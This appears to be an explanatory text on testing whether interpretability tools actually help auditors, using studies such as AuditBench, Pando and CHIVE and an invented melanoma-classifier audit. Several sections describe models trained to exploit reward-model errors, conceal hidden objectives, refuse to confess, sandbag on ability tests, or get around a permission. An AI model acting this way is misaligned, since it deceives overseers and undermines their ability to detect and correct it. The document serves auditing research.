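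Choosing an explanation method can also be a hidden search. Zhou, Huang and Li applied five explanation methods to three models that predict where certain proteins bind to DNA. The average correlation between two methods' scores never exceeded 0.373, and even the two methods that agreed most shared only about 13 of their 20 most important positions. When methods disagree this much, a researcher who tries all five and reports the best gets several chances of a match. For two of the five proteins, the highlighted positions almost never coincided with the known binding sites, yet Zhou, Huang and Li note that convincing examples were easy to pick out.

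Readers may misunderstand a study that publishes a corrected result if its most memorable picture shows the uncorrected one. The only figure in the dead salmon study showed the active voxels before correction. According to *Go Figure* (2025), this led many readers to misunderstand the study, even though its text repeatedly explained the point. *Go Figure* recommends printing the images from before and after correction side by side.

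## Audits with and without the explanation tool

An explanation can be correct and still tell an investigator nothing new. If a language model flatters its users in every conversation, an internal feature labelled "flattery" adds little to what anyone could learn by chatting with the model. To find out what a tool contributes, researchers give investigators the same task with and without it, and credit the tool only with the difference:

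uplift = success rate with the tool − success rate without it

The null hypothesis is that auditors perform equally well with and without the explanation tool. Adebayo and colleagues' user study made this kind of comparison by showing some of its 200 participants only the network's predictions.

The groups with and without the tool need the same time, the same access to the model and the same number of guesses. The group without the tool should also get any other information that comes with the explanations. For instance, if a tool reports which features are active while the model answers 50 well-chosen questions, investigators without the tool should see the model's answers to those questions, because the answers alone might reveal the problem.

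### Four teams and a hidden objective

In an auditing game, one group of researchers plants a flaw in a model and others try to find it. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game with four teams. The organisers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit errors in reward models, which are AI systems that score a model's answers during training in place of human judges. They invented 52 such errors, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught the model that all 52 were real and trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models. They also trained it never to admit this.

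The teams did not know how the organisers had trained the model. After a period of open investigation, they learned of one odd behaviour and had to identify its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. Three of the four teams succeeded, and the team that failed was the only one without access to the training data.

This is weak evidence that the data mattered, because if it had made no difference, the one team that failed would still have been the team without data one time in four. The game provides even less evidence about explanation methods, because it did not compare teams that differed only in whether they had one. All four teams investigated the same flawed model, so the game did not measure a false alarm rate. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance.

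The fastest successful audit used a sparse autoencoder and took one researcher 90 minutes. The team prompted the model with a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked at which features became active. One feature responded to text about reward model errors, which led the team to the training documents that explained the model's behaviour. Anthropic later gave the same sentence to a search engine that ranks documents by similarity of meaning. It found the documents equally well, so finding them did not require the autoencoder.

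The autoencoder did better when the audit started from a symptom, such as the model adding chocolate to an omelette recipe. Searching the training data with that recipe returned only other recipes. Some of the features active while the model wrote the recipe were about reward model errors, and switching these features on and off showed that they caused the model to add chocolate.

### Thirteen sets of tools on 56 models

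People can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so newer studies mostly use AI agents as investigators. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. These included flattery, secretly favouring Russia's interests, and inventing citations on AI safety.

There were four models for each behaviour. Two learned it from conversations that demonstrate it, and two from 40,000 invented documents that describe it. One model of each pair then learned not to confess the behaviour by imitating answers with the confessions edited out. The other was trained with KTO, which also penalised the original confessions.

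The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. In every configuration it could chat with the model, and in 12 of the 13 it also had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten possible hidden behaviours, and it succeeded if any of them matched the planted one. Each configuration had 16 runs on each of the 56 models, for a total of 896 audits.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
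|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's messages, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

"Generated prompts" means that a second language model wrote up to 100 varied inputs at once and returned all the results. None of these three tools uses the model's internal activity. Honesty steering, which adds a direction for honesty to that activity, was one of five internal tools. The others were another kind of steering, a sparse autoencoder, a method that reads word predictions from a middle layer, and activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's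 activity.

How much the internal tools helped depended on the training. These are their average effects compared with chat alone:

| Behaviour learned from | Trained not to confess by | Average effect of the five internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Edited answers | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Edited answers | Within 1 point of zero |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | KTO | −3.8 points |

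The four groups are the same size, so the overall average is almost exactly zero. This is partly because of honesty steering. The other four internal tools must have averaged about 38 or 39%, roughly three points above chat alone.

Even the gain in the first row may be slightly too high, because Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 models, including six of the 14 in that row. One of those six opposes AI regulation, and it is also the paper's example of sparse autoencoders helping. The agent identified its behaviour in 8 of 16 runs with the autoencoder and in 1 of 16 without it. If the autoencoder made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur about 0.8% of the time. But Sheshadri and colleagues chose this example from 672 tool-model pairings, among which a few such gaps would be expected by chance. The evidence for activation oracles on the same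 model is much stronger, with the behaviour identified in 14 of 16 runs. Two of the tools with generated prompts reached 15 of 16.

### Useful evidence that goes unused

A low uplift can mean that a tool's output is uninformative or that the investigator used it badly. AuditBench contains clear cases of bad use. For a model that cheats on programming tests, the autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating. The agents also never tried raw text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available.

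Tools can also distract from better methods. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to follow up ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted behaviour.

The generated prompts serve as a kind of positive control. They raised the success rate by 16 to 22 points, which shows that this agent can turn good evidence into correct answers, at least when the evidence is text written by the model. A stronger agent might still get more from lists of features.

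### What the missing clean models would show

All 56 AuditBench models have a planted behaviour, so the benchmark, like Casper and colleagues' trojan benchmark, gives no false alarm rate. An agent can report nine behaviours that a model doesn't have and still succeed if the tenth is correct. Some successes may also come from suspicions that an agent would have about any model, such as that it flatters users.

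Auditing the original Llama model and scoring the agent's guesses against each of the 14 behaviours would measure both problems. Comparing each tool with chat alone cancels out lucky guesses only if the tool doesn't change what the agent tends to guess, and some tools clearly do. Honesty steering, for example, often caused models to output confessions to faults they did not have, which led agents to follow false leads.

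*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included benign models. One team prepared five models, only some of which sandbagged, meaning they deliberately underperformed on a test of ability, and another team tried to identify which. A small amount of extra training, with a single correct demonstration of the task, consistently restored the sandbagging models' full performance. The same training sometimes improved the benign models too, so an auditor who treated any improvement as proof of sandbagging would wrongly flag some of them. A study of sandbagging models alone would not have revealed these false positives.

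Planted models, like clean ones, can have flaws that nobody intended, and the scoring rule counts a correct report of such a flaw as wrong. In about 20% of 11,060 audit transcripts from an early version of AuditBench, the model finished its own message and then wrote the user's next one. Almost all of these models had been trained with KTO, and a mistake in the KTO training data caused the problem. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the audits.

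### Models that can explain themselves

A tool that examines a model's internals may seem to reveal a hidden rule that the model would have stated if asked. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to separate what such tools reveal from what the model would say when asked. They trained 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma-2-2B, to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named facts. Each copy learned its own hidden decision tree, which used one to four of the facts.

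One third of the copies learned to give the true reason after each answer. Another third learned to give a false reason, citing only facts that the tree did not use. The rest learned to answer without giving reasons.

An agent saw ten of a copy's decisions, and in most conditions also the output of one tool on those ten cases. It wrote down what it thought the rule was, and a second language model applied this rule to the other 90 cases. These are the average percentages of correct predictions:

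| Information added to the ten examples | No reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| RelP, a method related to the gradient | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking a model works best if it gives true reasons. Otherwise RelP works best, with an uplift of about four or five points. The autoencoder and two methods that read words from the model's activity brought no benefit. Circuit tracing, which maps the paths through which features influence an answer, scored about two points below the baseline in two of the three conditions, though this may be noise. The 90% confidence intervals extend about two points either side of each estimate.

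Zhong and colleagues also tested a simple program that was given only the ten examples and the fact that the hidden rule was a decision tree. It scored 77.1, 76.3 and 78.5, about the same as the gradient. In the condition with false reasons, it also scored almost the same as RelP. Knowing the general form of the rule therefore helped about as much as some kinds of access to the model's internals.

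Accuracy understates what RelP revealed, however. The agents' rules also received an F1 score for naming the right facts, which falls if they miss relevant facts or include irrelevant ones. For models that gave no reasons, RelP raised this score from 61.6 to 78.4. Agents often knew which facts mattered but could not work out the exact thresholds from ten examples. In many audits, knowing which facts the model uses would be enough. For example, if a model checks whether anyone is watching before deciding whether to break a safety rule, an auditor can recognise the problem without knowing the threshold.

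The other tools may have failed because their scores depended less on whether a fact was part of the hidden rule. Zhong and colleagues found that this accounted for 56% of the variation in scores for RelP, 19% for the gradient, and at most about 2% for the other methods. Scores from the method that reads word predictions from the middle layers depended mainly on which fact was being scored, whether or not the model used it.

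The paper gives a mathematical limit on uplift as well:

0 ≤ A(with tool) − A(without tool) ≤ √(I/2)

Here A is the accuracy of the best possible predictor, and I is the information, in nats, that the tool's output adds about the correct answer once the investigator has the examples, the model's own explanation and the new case. If a tool adds 0.01 nats, its uplift cannot exceed √0.005, or about 7 percentage points. If it only repeats what the investigator already has, both I and the uplift are zero. The lower limit on uplift is zero because the best possible predictor can ignore a useless tool, but such a tool may mislead a real investigator.

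### Predicting the effect of an edited prompt

Both benchmarks use planted behaviours. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studies mistakes and oddities that arise naturally. Its system, CHIVE, runs a language model 30 times on each of thousands of prompts, most from real conversations. An AI investigator picks out unexpected behaviours, edits the prompts and measures how often each behaviour still occurs.

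In one case, Gemma-3-27B described a short function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 answers, it gave the output range for the inputs 10 and 2 as 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. After the investigator renamed the parameters to a and b, it made this mistake in 1 of 30 answers, so the original names had apparently caused the mistake.

Each edit becomes a test question in which another agent estimates the probability that the edit changes the behaviour. The correct answer is yes if the measured rate of the behaviour moved by at least 50 percentage points and no if it moved by at most 15. The study leaves out edits in between. The correct answers therefore do not depend on anyone's explanation. With 30 responses before the edit and 30 after, the standard error of the change is at most 13 points, so an edit with no real effect would rarely show a change of 50 points.

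The baseline agent read only the transcript. Other agents could also call a tool up to five times. The tools were activation oracles, sparse autoencoders, and a natural-language autoencoder, which describes the activity at a chosen word in ordinary sentences. These are the AUC scores on 1,294 questions about Gemma:

| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
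| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the three agents, and two tools clearly made Gemini perform worse. The result was the same for a second model, Qwen3-8B. Neither more tool calls nor an overnight search by Claude Fable 5 for better instructions made a difference.

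The tools influenced the agents' predictions. The natural-language autoencoder made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Opus's sensitivity to edits that mattered fell from 73% to 63%, and its false alarm rate on edits that didn't matter fell from 26% to 19%. This is the pattern to expect if the tool changed how much evidence Opus required before predicting an effect, without improving its ability to tell the two kinds of edit apart.

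The tool's descriptions contained relevant clues. A judge that did not know the answers found at least one supporting clue for 47% of the edits that mattered and 30% of the others, a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. But adding the clues to the prediction from the transcript raised the AUC by only 0.001, so they mostly repeated what the agent could already read there. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but only 3 of the 479 edits that mattered had a description stating that the edited part caused the behaviour.

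Some clues were misleading. In one conversation, Gemma filled in "xqc" as the name of a streaming channel, which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated function. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the autoencoder's descriptions often mentioned famous streamers, so the agent concluded that Gemma had chosen the name for its fame. It wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference.

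### Does the null result carry over?

Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons for caution. This task doesn't require an explanation tool, because anyone who can run the model can test an edited prompt directly. The tools are most valuable where no clean edit exists, for example when a model may have suspected it was being tested without saying so. Most of CHIVE's behaviours are also simple, such as coding errors and odd choices in stories, and more sophisticated behaviour may have clearer internal representations. The agents could read the model's activity but not change it through steering or other interventions, because that would have come close to running the experiment they had to predict. The effects of some edits may be impossible to predict without running them, so nobody knows the highest attainable score.

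These differences are real, but they are not evidence that the tools work in the harder cases. The study treats failure on simple, checkable behaviours as a bad sign for the others.

Another defence of internal tools is that they are meant to suggest hypotheses, which investigators then test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause and asked for five guesses. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. Four cases is a small sample, and the descriptions may have given away the causes because their writers already knew them. Still, a claim that a tool helps generate hypotheses needs this kind of comparison with guesses made without the tool.

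### Traces of narrow training

The best evidence that explanation tools help audits comes from a tool that compares a model before and after additional training. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran both versions on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text and averaged the difference in their activations at each of the first five token positions. They then translated these differences into words and also added them to the retrained model's activations. With the differences added, a model trained on false facts about baking wrote recipes when asked for a joke.

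They gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to describe what the additional training was for. Agents without the tool received the model's normal answers to the same 20 prompts that the tool had used. A grader who knew the answer scored each description from 1 to 5. For most of the 33 models, a description needed the general topic to score a 2 and specific details to score a 4 or 5.

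| Agent | Questions it could ask | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With the tool | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without the tool | 50 | 39% | 1% |

This is a large improvement over a strong baseline, which had ten times as many questions. The advantage is unlikely to be a quirk of one agent or grader, because it remained with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent and with two other models as graders.

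Minder and colleagues argue that the uplift depends on how researchers make such models, because training on a single topic rewards a model for keeping that topic active all the time, even when it reads unrelated text. To support this, they replaced the retrained model's activity along the difference with the original model's activity, which made the retrained model worse at predicting its training data. Their matched controls, which used differences between the model's activity at two random positions, had far smaller effects.

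When the training data included as much ordinary text as text on the topic, the agents no longer averaged above grade 2. This may be partly because some models also learned the false facts less well. Broad training of the kind that turns a model into a chatbot left few or no traces.

This may partly explain the pattern in AuditBench. Internal tools helped most on the models trained on 40,000 documents about one behaviour. For the models trained on conversations, half the examples were general chat. The two groups also differed in other ways, so this is only a plausible explanation.

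It also fits with CHIVE. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a planted behaviour tends to show up as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, so an investigator can look for anything out of place. The cause of a natural mistake is usually in the prompt already, like the names max and min, so nothing stands out. Internal tools may therefore be good at detecting narrow training, including a clumsy attempt to plant a backdoor, but of little use for explaining a particular mistake.

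### Test prompts built from explanations

Explanations can also guide the search for new failures. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) explains an unwanted output by masking words in the prompt, running the model repeatedly and recording how often the unwanted output still appears. A word counts as an explanation if masking it lowers that rate below a chosen limit.

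In one test, the model wrote articles from news headlines, and a classifier judged whether the articles leaned to the right. The test used 100 new headlines in which 20 words were frequent, the ones most often responsible in explanations of earlier headlines. The model wrote right-leaning articles for 49.8% of these headlines, compared with 38.3% for 100 random headlines (p = 0.008). The words therefore predicted the model's behaviour on new prompts.

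Random headlines are a weak control because words such as "Trump" and "Netanyahu" select headlines about politics, and any list of words from headlines that had produced right-leaning articles might do the same. To test whether the explanations helped, researchers need to compare the words chosen using explanations with others chosen from the same headlines without them.

Another test in the paper, on toxic text, has this control. The model produced toxic text for only 0.6% of ordinary test prompts. Goethals and colleagues had a language model write new prompts from sets of five words. Prompts built from words in the explanations produced toxic text 3.0% of the time, compared with 2.3% for prompts built from random words in the worst original prompts. With 100 prompts of each kind, the standard error of this difference is about two percentage points, so the result is not good evidence that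 the explanations helped.

The explanations may have been noisy. To qualify as an explanation, a masked prompt had to produce toxic text in fewer than 5 of 100 runs, but some of the original prompts did so in only about 6. If a prompt's true rate is 6%, the count will fall below 5 about 28% of the time even when the masked word has no effect. A prompt of 20 such words would then yield five or six false explanations on average.

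A third test used random sentences as a matched control. Given long story prompts, the model wrote text with an average negativity of 0.39. Paraphrasing the sentences named in the explanations lowered this to 0.28, but paraphrasing the same number of random sentences lowered it to 0.31. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on which sentences were paraphrased.

### Claims about deployed models

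Anthropic's system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5, which describe the tests run on each model, use readings of the model's internals for questions without a known answer. According to Karvonen and colleagues, these questions include whether the model privately suspected it was being tested or reasoned about how it would be graded. The cards mostly hedge these findings because nothing else can confirm them.

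In a post accompanying the CHIVE paper, Karvonen and colleagues consider what the results mean for such claims. Several of them work at Anthropic, so they are assessing their own company's practice. They note that the cards often describe what a model believed, for example that it viewed getting around a permission as "a legitimate strategy". Such a description reassures readers only if it implies that the model would have stopped had it thought otherwise. CHIVE tested claims about what would have happened under different conditions, and the tools did not improve predictions for those claims.

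Researchers can test the implied claim with an intervention and matched controls, but even a positive result would not show that the reading told investigators anything beyond the transcript, which may include the model's written reasoning. Showing that requires a comparison with investigators who read only the transcript. According to the post, most case studies in system cards lack this comparison, so readers usually can't tell how much the tools added. The post suggests that future cards at least separate what is visible in the transcript from what appears only in the tool's output.

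The transcript-only readers would need to write down their conclusions before seeing any internal readings, because a suspicious passage is easy to find in hindsight. The audit should also test both the readers and the tool on episodes in which the model behaved properly, as negative controls.

The timing of a reading also matters. Investigators often take readings after the model has acted, but Karvonen and colleagues warn that a representation of past deception may be very different from an intention to deceive. A model that rereads its own transcript might represent the deception in it for the same reason a human reader would notice it.

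## One claim tested from start to finish

This section uses an invented audit, with invented numbers, to show how these controls work together. Findings from real studies appear under the studies' names. A hospital is considering a classifier that labels close-up photographs of skin lesions as melanoma or harmless. An auditor runs a heat-map method on it and gets eight regions that may be misleading the classifier. The strongest candidate is the upper right corner, where a ruler often appears.

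The suspicion is reasonable because doctors measure the lesions that worry them, so rulers are more common in pictures of melanoma, as Attia and Mukherjee (2026) point out in *CAMEO*. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) also found a neuron in a melanoma classifier that responds to measurement scale bars, and the classifier used this neuron slightly more for melanoma.

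But a heat map alone can't show whether the model relies on what the map highlights. Attia and Mukherjee's maps also highlighted rulers in the upper right corner, which they attribute to the map method's strong response to sharp edges. They erased the highlights there before using the maps. *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (2019), by contrast, found that its maps highlighted the dark corners of a photograph and concluded that the model had learned to rely on them.

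### The claim and the pass marks

Before opening the test images, the auditor writes down the claim that the classifier relies on rulers in the upper right corner and therefore calls some harmless lesions melanoma. The plan has three tests.

| Test | Measure | Control | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region test | Share of diagnoses that flip when natural-looking skin replaces the region | Matched regions | At least 5 points above the matched average, and p at or below 0.05/8 |
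| Whole-procedure test | Share of models flagged | Models with a planted ruler cue, and clean models | A flagged model is more likely than not to have the flaw |
| Consequence test | Share of harmless lesions called melanoma, with and without a ruler | Repeat photographs without a ruler | A rise at least 5 points larger than between repeats, and p at or below 0.05 |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from this kind of discipline because such work aims to find hypotheses. The auditor could therefore look through any number of heat maps before making the claim.

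The region test divides the 0.05 threshold by eight because the auditor will test all eight candidates (the Bonferroni correction). *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) used the same corrected threshold to test eight concepts that explanation methods had ranked highly for a network that predicts people's age from brain scans. Three passed a test of whether the predictions depended on each concept after accounting for age and the other seven. Blood pressure (p = 0.0065) and household income (p = 0.011) would also have passed without the correction. The region test also requires a minimum difference, because a trivial effect can pass the threshold. By the study's own measure, each of the three concepts that passed explained at most 0.4% of the variation in the predictions.

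The plan specifies natural-looking skin because a crude replacement can itself act as a cue. Attia and Mukherjee trained a classifier on photographs whose backgrounds they had painted a single flat colour. It correctly classified 78.7% of ordinary test photographs, but only 56.4% when textured synthetic skin replaced the background. They concluded that the flat colour had given the classifier a new shortcut.

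### Testing the corner against matched regions

The auditor replaces the corner in 400 photographs that were not used in the search. The diagnosis flips in 72 of them, or 18%, with a 95% interval of roughly 14 to 22%. Replacing a matched region instead flips the diagnosis in 30 photographs on average, or 7.5%. The difference of 10.5 percentage points is above the minimum.

The matched regions have the same area as the corner and are as far from the lesion, and replacing them changes the pixels by about the same amount. Like the corner, each region stays in the same place in all 400 photographs. If the auditor picked a new random spot in every photograph, differences between places would average out and the flip counts would cluster tightly around 30. Any fixed region somewhat above that average would then look exceptional.

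The auditor starts with 99 matched regions. None flips as many diagnoses as the corner, so the formula used for random networks gives p = 1/100 = 0.01. The corrected mark is 0.05/8 = 0.00625, so the corner does not pass. It could not have passed, however strong the effect, because the smallest possible p-value with B draws is 1/(B + 1). Reaching the mark requires

1/(B + 1) ≤ 0.00625, so B ≥ 159

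Leaving out the added 1, the error Phipson and Smyth warned about, would have given p = 0 and passed the claim wrongly. If the auditor had chosen the corner alone before opening the test images, the significance threshold would have been 0.05 and 99 draws would have been enough.

With the minimum of 159 draws, a single matched region that flips as many diagnoses as the corner would raise p above the threshold. If 0.3% of all possible matched regions flip that many, at least one would turn up in 159 draws about 38% of the time (1 − 0.997¹⁵⁹), and the corner would fail the test. With 999 draws, the corner would still pass if up to five matched regions flipped that many.

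The auditor therefore extends the test to 999 draws. Three are at least as high as the corner, so p = 4/1,000 = 0.004, which passes. None of the other seven candidates passes. Adding data after a disappointing result usually makes false positives more likely, but here the first run could not have produced a pass, so it gave the corner no extra chance of passing.

The draws also need to differ from one another. *Exact testing with random permutations* proves that the formula is exact for shuffled data if, among other conditions, no draw is equivalent to another or to the original arrangement. For image regions, 999 patches that differ by a pixel or two would provide little more evidence than one comparison.

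### Running the whole procedure on 40 other models

The auditor now trains 20 models with a planted ruler cue and 20 clean ones, following the design of the planted-flaw studies. The auditor runs each model through the whole procedure, from heat maps to the region test, and flags it if the upper right corner is among its eight candidates and passes the test.

| Models | Flagged | Rate | 95% interval |
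|---|---|---|---|
| With a planted ruler cue | 16 of 20 | 80% | 56 to 94% |
| Clean | 3 of 20 | 15% | 3 to 38% |

This test has to include the search because a procedure can accept a correct answer when given one and still fail to find it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* gives an example from physics, where a pair of tests was used to check simplified descriptions of artificial systems. The tests accepted all 24 correct descriptions when the study supplied them, but only 17 of 24 when the study's search had to estimate them first.

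All 40 models also need to be tested on the same photographs as the suspect classifier, because the false alarm rate can depend on the photographs. Rane and colleagues trained a skin-cancer classifier on images that didn't contain a microscope lens, then examined it with test sets in which this artefact was increasingly concentrated among the melanomas. As this correlation rose, a linear probe assigned the artefact more importance, up to 12% of the total for all concepts, although the classifier could not have learned to use it. Their method, which accounts for correlations between concepts, assigned it less than 1%.

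The planted cue should be about as strong as the suspected one. *Hide and Seek* (2026) measured how strongly its classifiers relied on a planted coloured block by comparing their accuracy on images with and without it.

### Why clean models get flagged

Chance does not explain the three flagged clean models. If the corner were an ordinary region for clean models, each would be flagged at most 0.625% of the time, so the expected number flagged among 20 would be at most about 0.1.

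A more likely reason is that the corner sometimes contains informative skin, such as the edge of a large lesion. Replacing the corner in those images removes evidence that a good classifier should use. The region test shows that a region matters more than comparable ones, but not that relying on it is a flaw.

The same ambiguity affects real measurements. Attia and Mukherjee kept each lesion, replaced the skin around it with six synthetic skin tones, and found that 19.8% of their baseline classifier's diagnoses flipped. After they retrained it on photographs with varied backgrounds, the figure was 5.4%. The two figures are comparable because both classifiers were tested on the same altered images. But the software's outlines of the lesions had an average overlap of only 0.42 with those drawn by dermatologists, where 1 is a perfect match. Some of the 19.8% may therefore come from painting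 over parts of the lesion.

To check whether rulers cause the changes in diagnosis, the auditor can separate photographs with a ruler in the corner from those without one. If replacing the corner changes the diagnosis equally often in both groups, the ruler is probably not the cause.

### From a flag to a probability

How likely is it that a flagged classifier has the flaw? This depends on how common the flaw is among classifiers of this kind. Suppose that 10% have it. Among 1,000 classifiers, 100 have the flaw and the procedure flags 80 of them. It also flags 135 of the 900 clean ones. As shares of all the classifiers,

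Pr(flaw | flagged) = 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.135) ≈ 37%

A flagged classifier is therefore more likely to be clean than flawed, and the procedure does not meet its pass mark. With a false alarm rate of 2% and the same sensitivity, the probability that a flagged classifier is flawed would be 0.08/(0.08 + 0.018), or about 82%.

The 37% figure is very uncertain. Combining the least favourable ends of the two intervals gives about 14%, and the most favourable ends give about 77%. The result depends just as much on the assumption that 10% of such classifiers rely on rulers. If half did, the probability after a flag would be 84%. Rulers are a known problem in skin photographs, so 10% may be too low for them, though it could be too high for a cue that nobody has reported before.

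More clean models would help, but showing that the false alarm rate is low takes many of them. If 20 clean models produced no alarms, the true rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 2%, the auditor would need 149 clean models with no alarms.

### Photographing lesions with and without a ruler

Testing the ruler directly takes far less work than training 149 models. The auditor photographs each of 200 harmless lesions three times in random order, twice without a ruler and once with one.

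The second plain photograph is necessary because a diagnosis can change for no obvious reason. Maron, Haggenmüller and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of convolutional neural networks in recognition of pigmented skin lesions*, tested three kinds of network on several photographs of the same lesions. All three were sensitive to differences that people would hardly notice.

| Change from the first plain photograph | Harmless to melanoma | Melanoma to harmless | Net rise in melanoma diagnoses |
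|---|---|---|---|
| Second plain photograph | 8 | 7 | 1 of 200 (0.5 points) |
| Photograph with a ruler | 31 | 5 | 26 of 200 (13 points) |

McNemar's test uses only the lesions whose diagnosis changed, and checks whether changes in the two directions are equally likely. For the ruler, p is about 0.00001. The rise with the ruler is also 12.5 points larger than the rise between the two plain photographs, so the result meets both criteria. Repeating the test with a blank strip of the same size would show whether the classifier responds to rulers in particular or to any object beside the lesion.

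The auditor can also run the 40 other models on these photographs. The models with the planted cue show whether the test detects reliance on rulers, and the clean models show how often it raises a false alarm. If a clean model was flagged because the skin itself is informative, a ruler should not change its output.

Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) ran a test like this on a commercial classifier in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*. They digitally added scale bars from six manufacturers to images of 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas. Without a bar, the classifier was right about 87.9% of the moles. With four of the six bars, this fell to between 0 and 43.9%, where 0 means it called every mole a melanoma. The other two bars had no significant effect, so an auditor who tested only one of those would have missed the problem.

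Only two of the bars significantly reduced the AUC. At least two others therefore raised false alarms without clearly worsening the ranking of melanomas above moles. A bar would have this effect if it raised the scores of all lesions by a similar amount. An auditor looking only at AUC could miss such a shift, although it would send many healthy patients for further tests. The share of melanomas the classifier caught did not change significantly, but 23 melanomas are too few to rule out a moderate change.

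An earlier study of the same kind, *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), used real ink. It compared photographs of 107 moles taken before and after someone marked the skin with a surgical pen. The classifier called 17 of the moles melanoma without the ink and 58 with it. Heat maps highlighted the ink, and this time the comparison of photographs supported them. Cropping the marked photographs tightly around the lesion reduced the number to 3, well below the original 17. Cropping must therefore have done more than remove the ink, so it would be a poor way to measure the ink's effect alone.

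A model's scores can reveal effects too small to change its diagnosis. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) added four purple dots, similar to a surgeon's ink marks, to synthetic images of light and dark skin, then measured the change in the model's log-probability of malignancy. Testing the dots on both skin tones shows whether they affect the score more for some patients than for others, which an average over all patients would hide.

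### What each pattern of results permits

In the imaginary audit, the evidence against the classifier comes mainly from the photographs, because the heat maps and region test produce too many false alarms to be enough on their own.

| Pattern of results | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| The corner fails the region test, and the test detects most planted cues | A strong effect of the corner alone is unlikely, but the classifier may get the same information elsewhere |
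| The corner fails the region test, and the test also misses most planted cues | None, because the test is too weak |
| The corner passes, but it also passes in many clean models | The corner matters, perhaps for good reasons |
| The corner passes, and it rarely does so in clean models | The flaw is likely if it is common enough among such classifiers |
| The corner passes, but a ruler changes no more diagnoses than a repeat photograph | Something in the corner matters, but probably not the kind of ruler tested |
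| The corner fails, but a ruler changes many diagnoses | The classifier has the flaw, and the heat-map procedure missed it |
| The corner passes in the suspect and in some clean models, and a ruler changes many diagnoses | The classifier has the flaw, but a flag from the same procedure would be weak evidence against the next classifier |
| All tests succeed, but auditors without heat maps find the flaw just as often | The flaw is real, but the heat maps did not help to find it |

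### What to report

- The claim, measures, controls and pass marks as written before the tests, and every later change, such as the extension from 99 to 999 draws.
- The results for all eight candidates, including the seven that failed.
- How the auditor replaced the regions and chose the matched ones.
- The number of photographs, draws and models, with an interval for each rate.
- The planted cues that the procedure missed and the clean models that it flagged.
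- The assumed share of flawed classifiers, and how the conclusion changes with it.
- Any rulers that had no effect.
- The explanations that remain possible. *The Dead Salmons* recommends reporting all of those that fit the evidence equally well, instead of picking one. Here, the classifier might respond to the ruler's markings or only to its straight edge.
- The cameras, rulers, skin tones and kinds of lesion to which the result applies.
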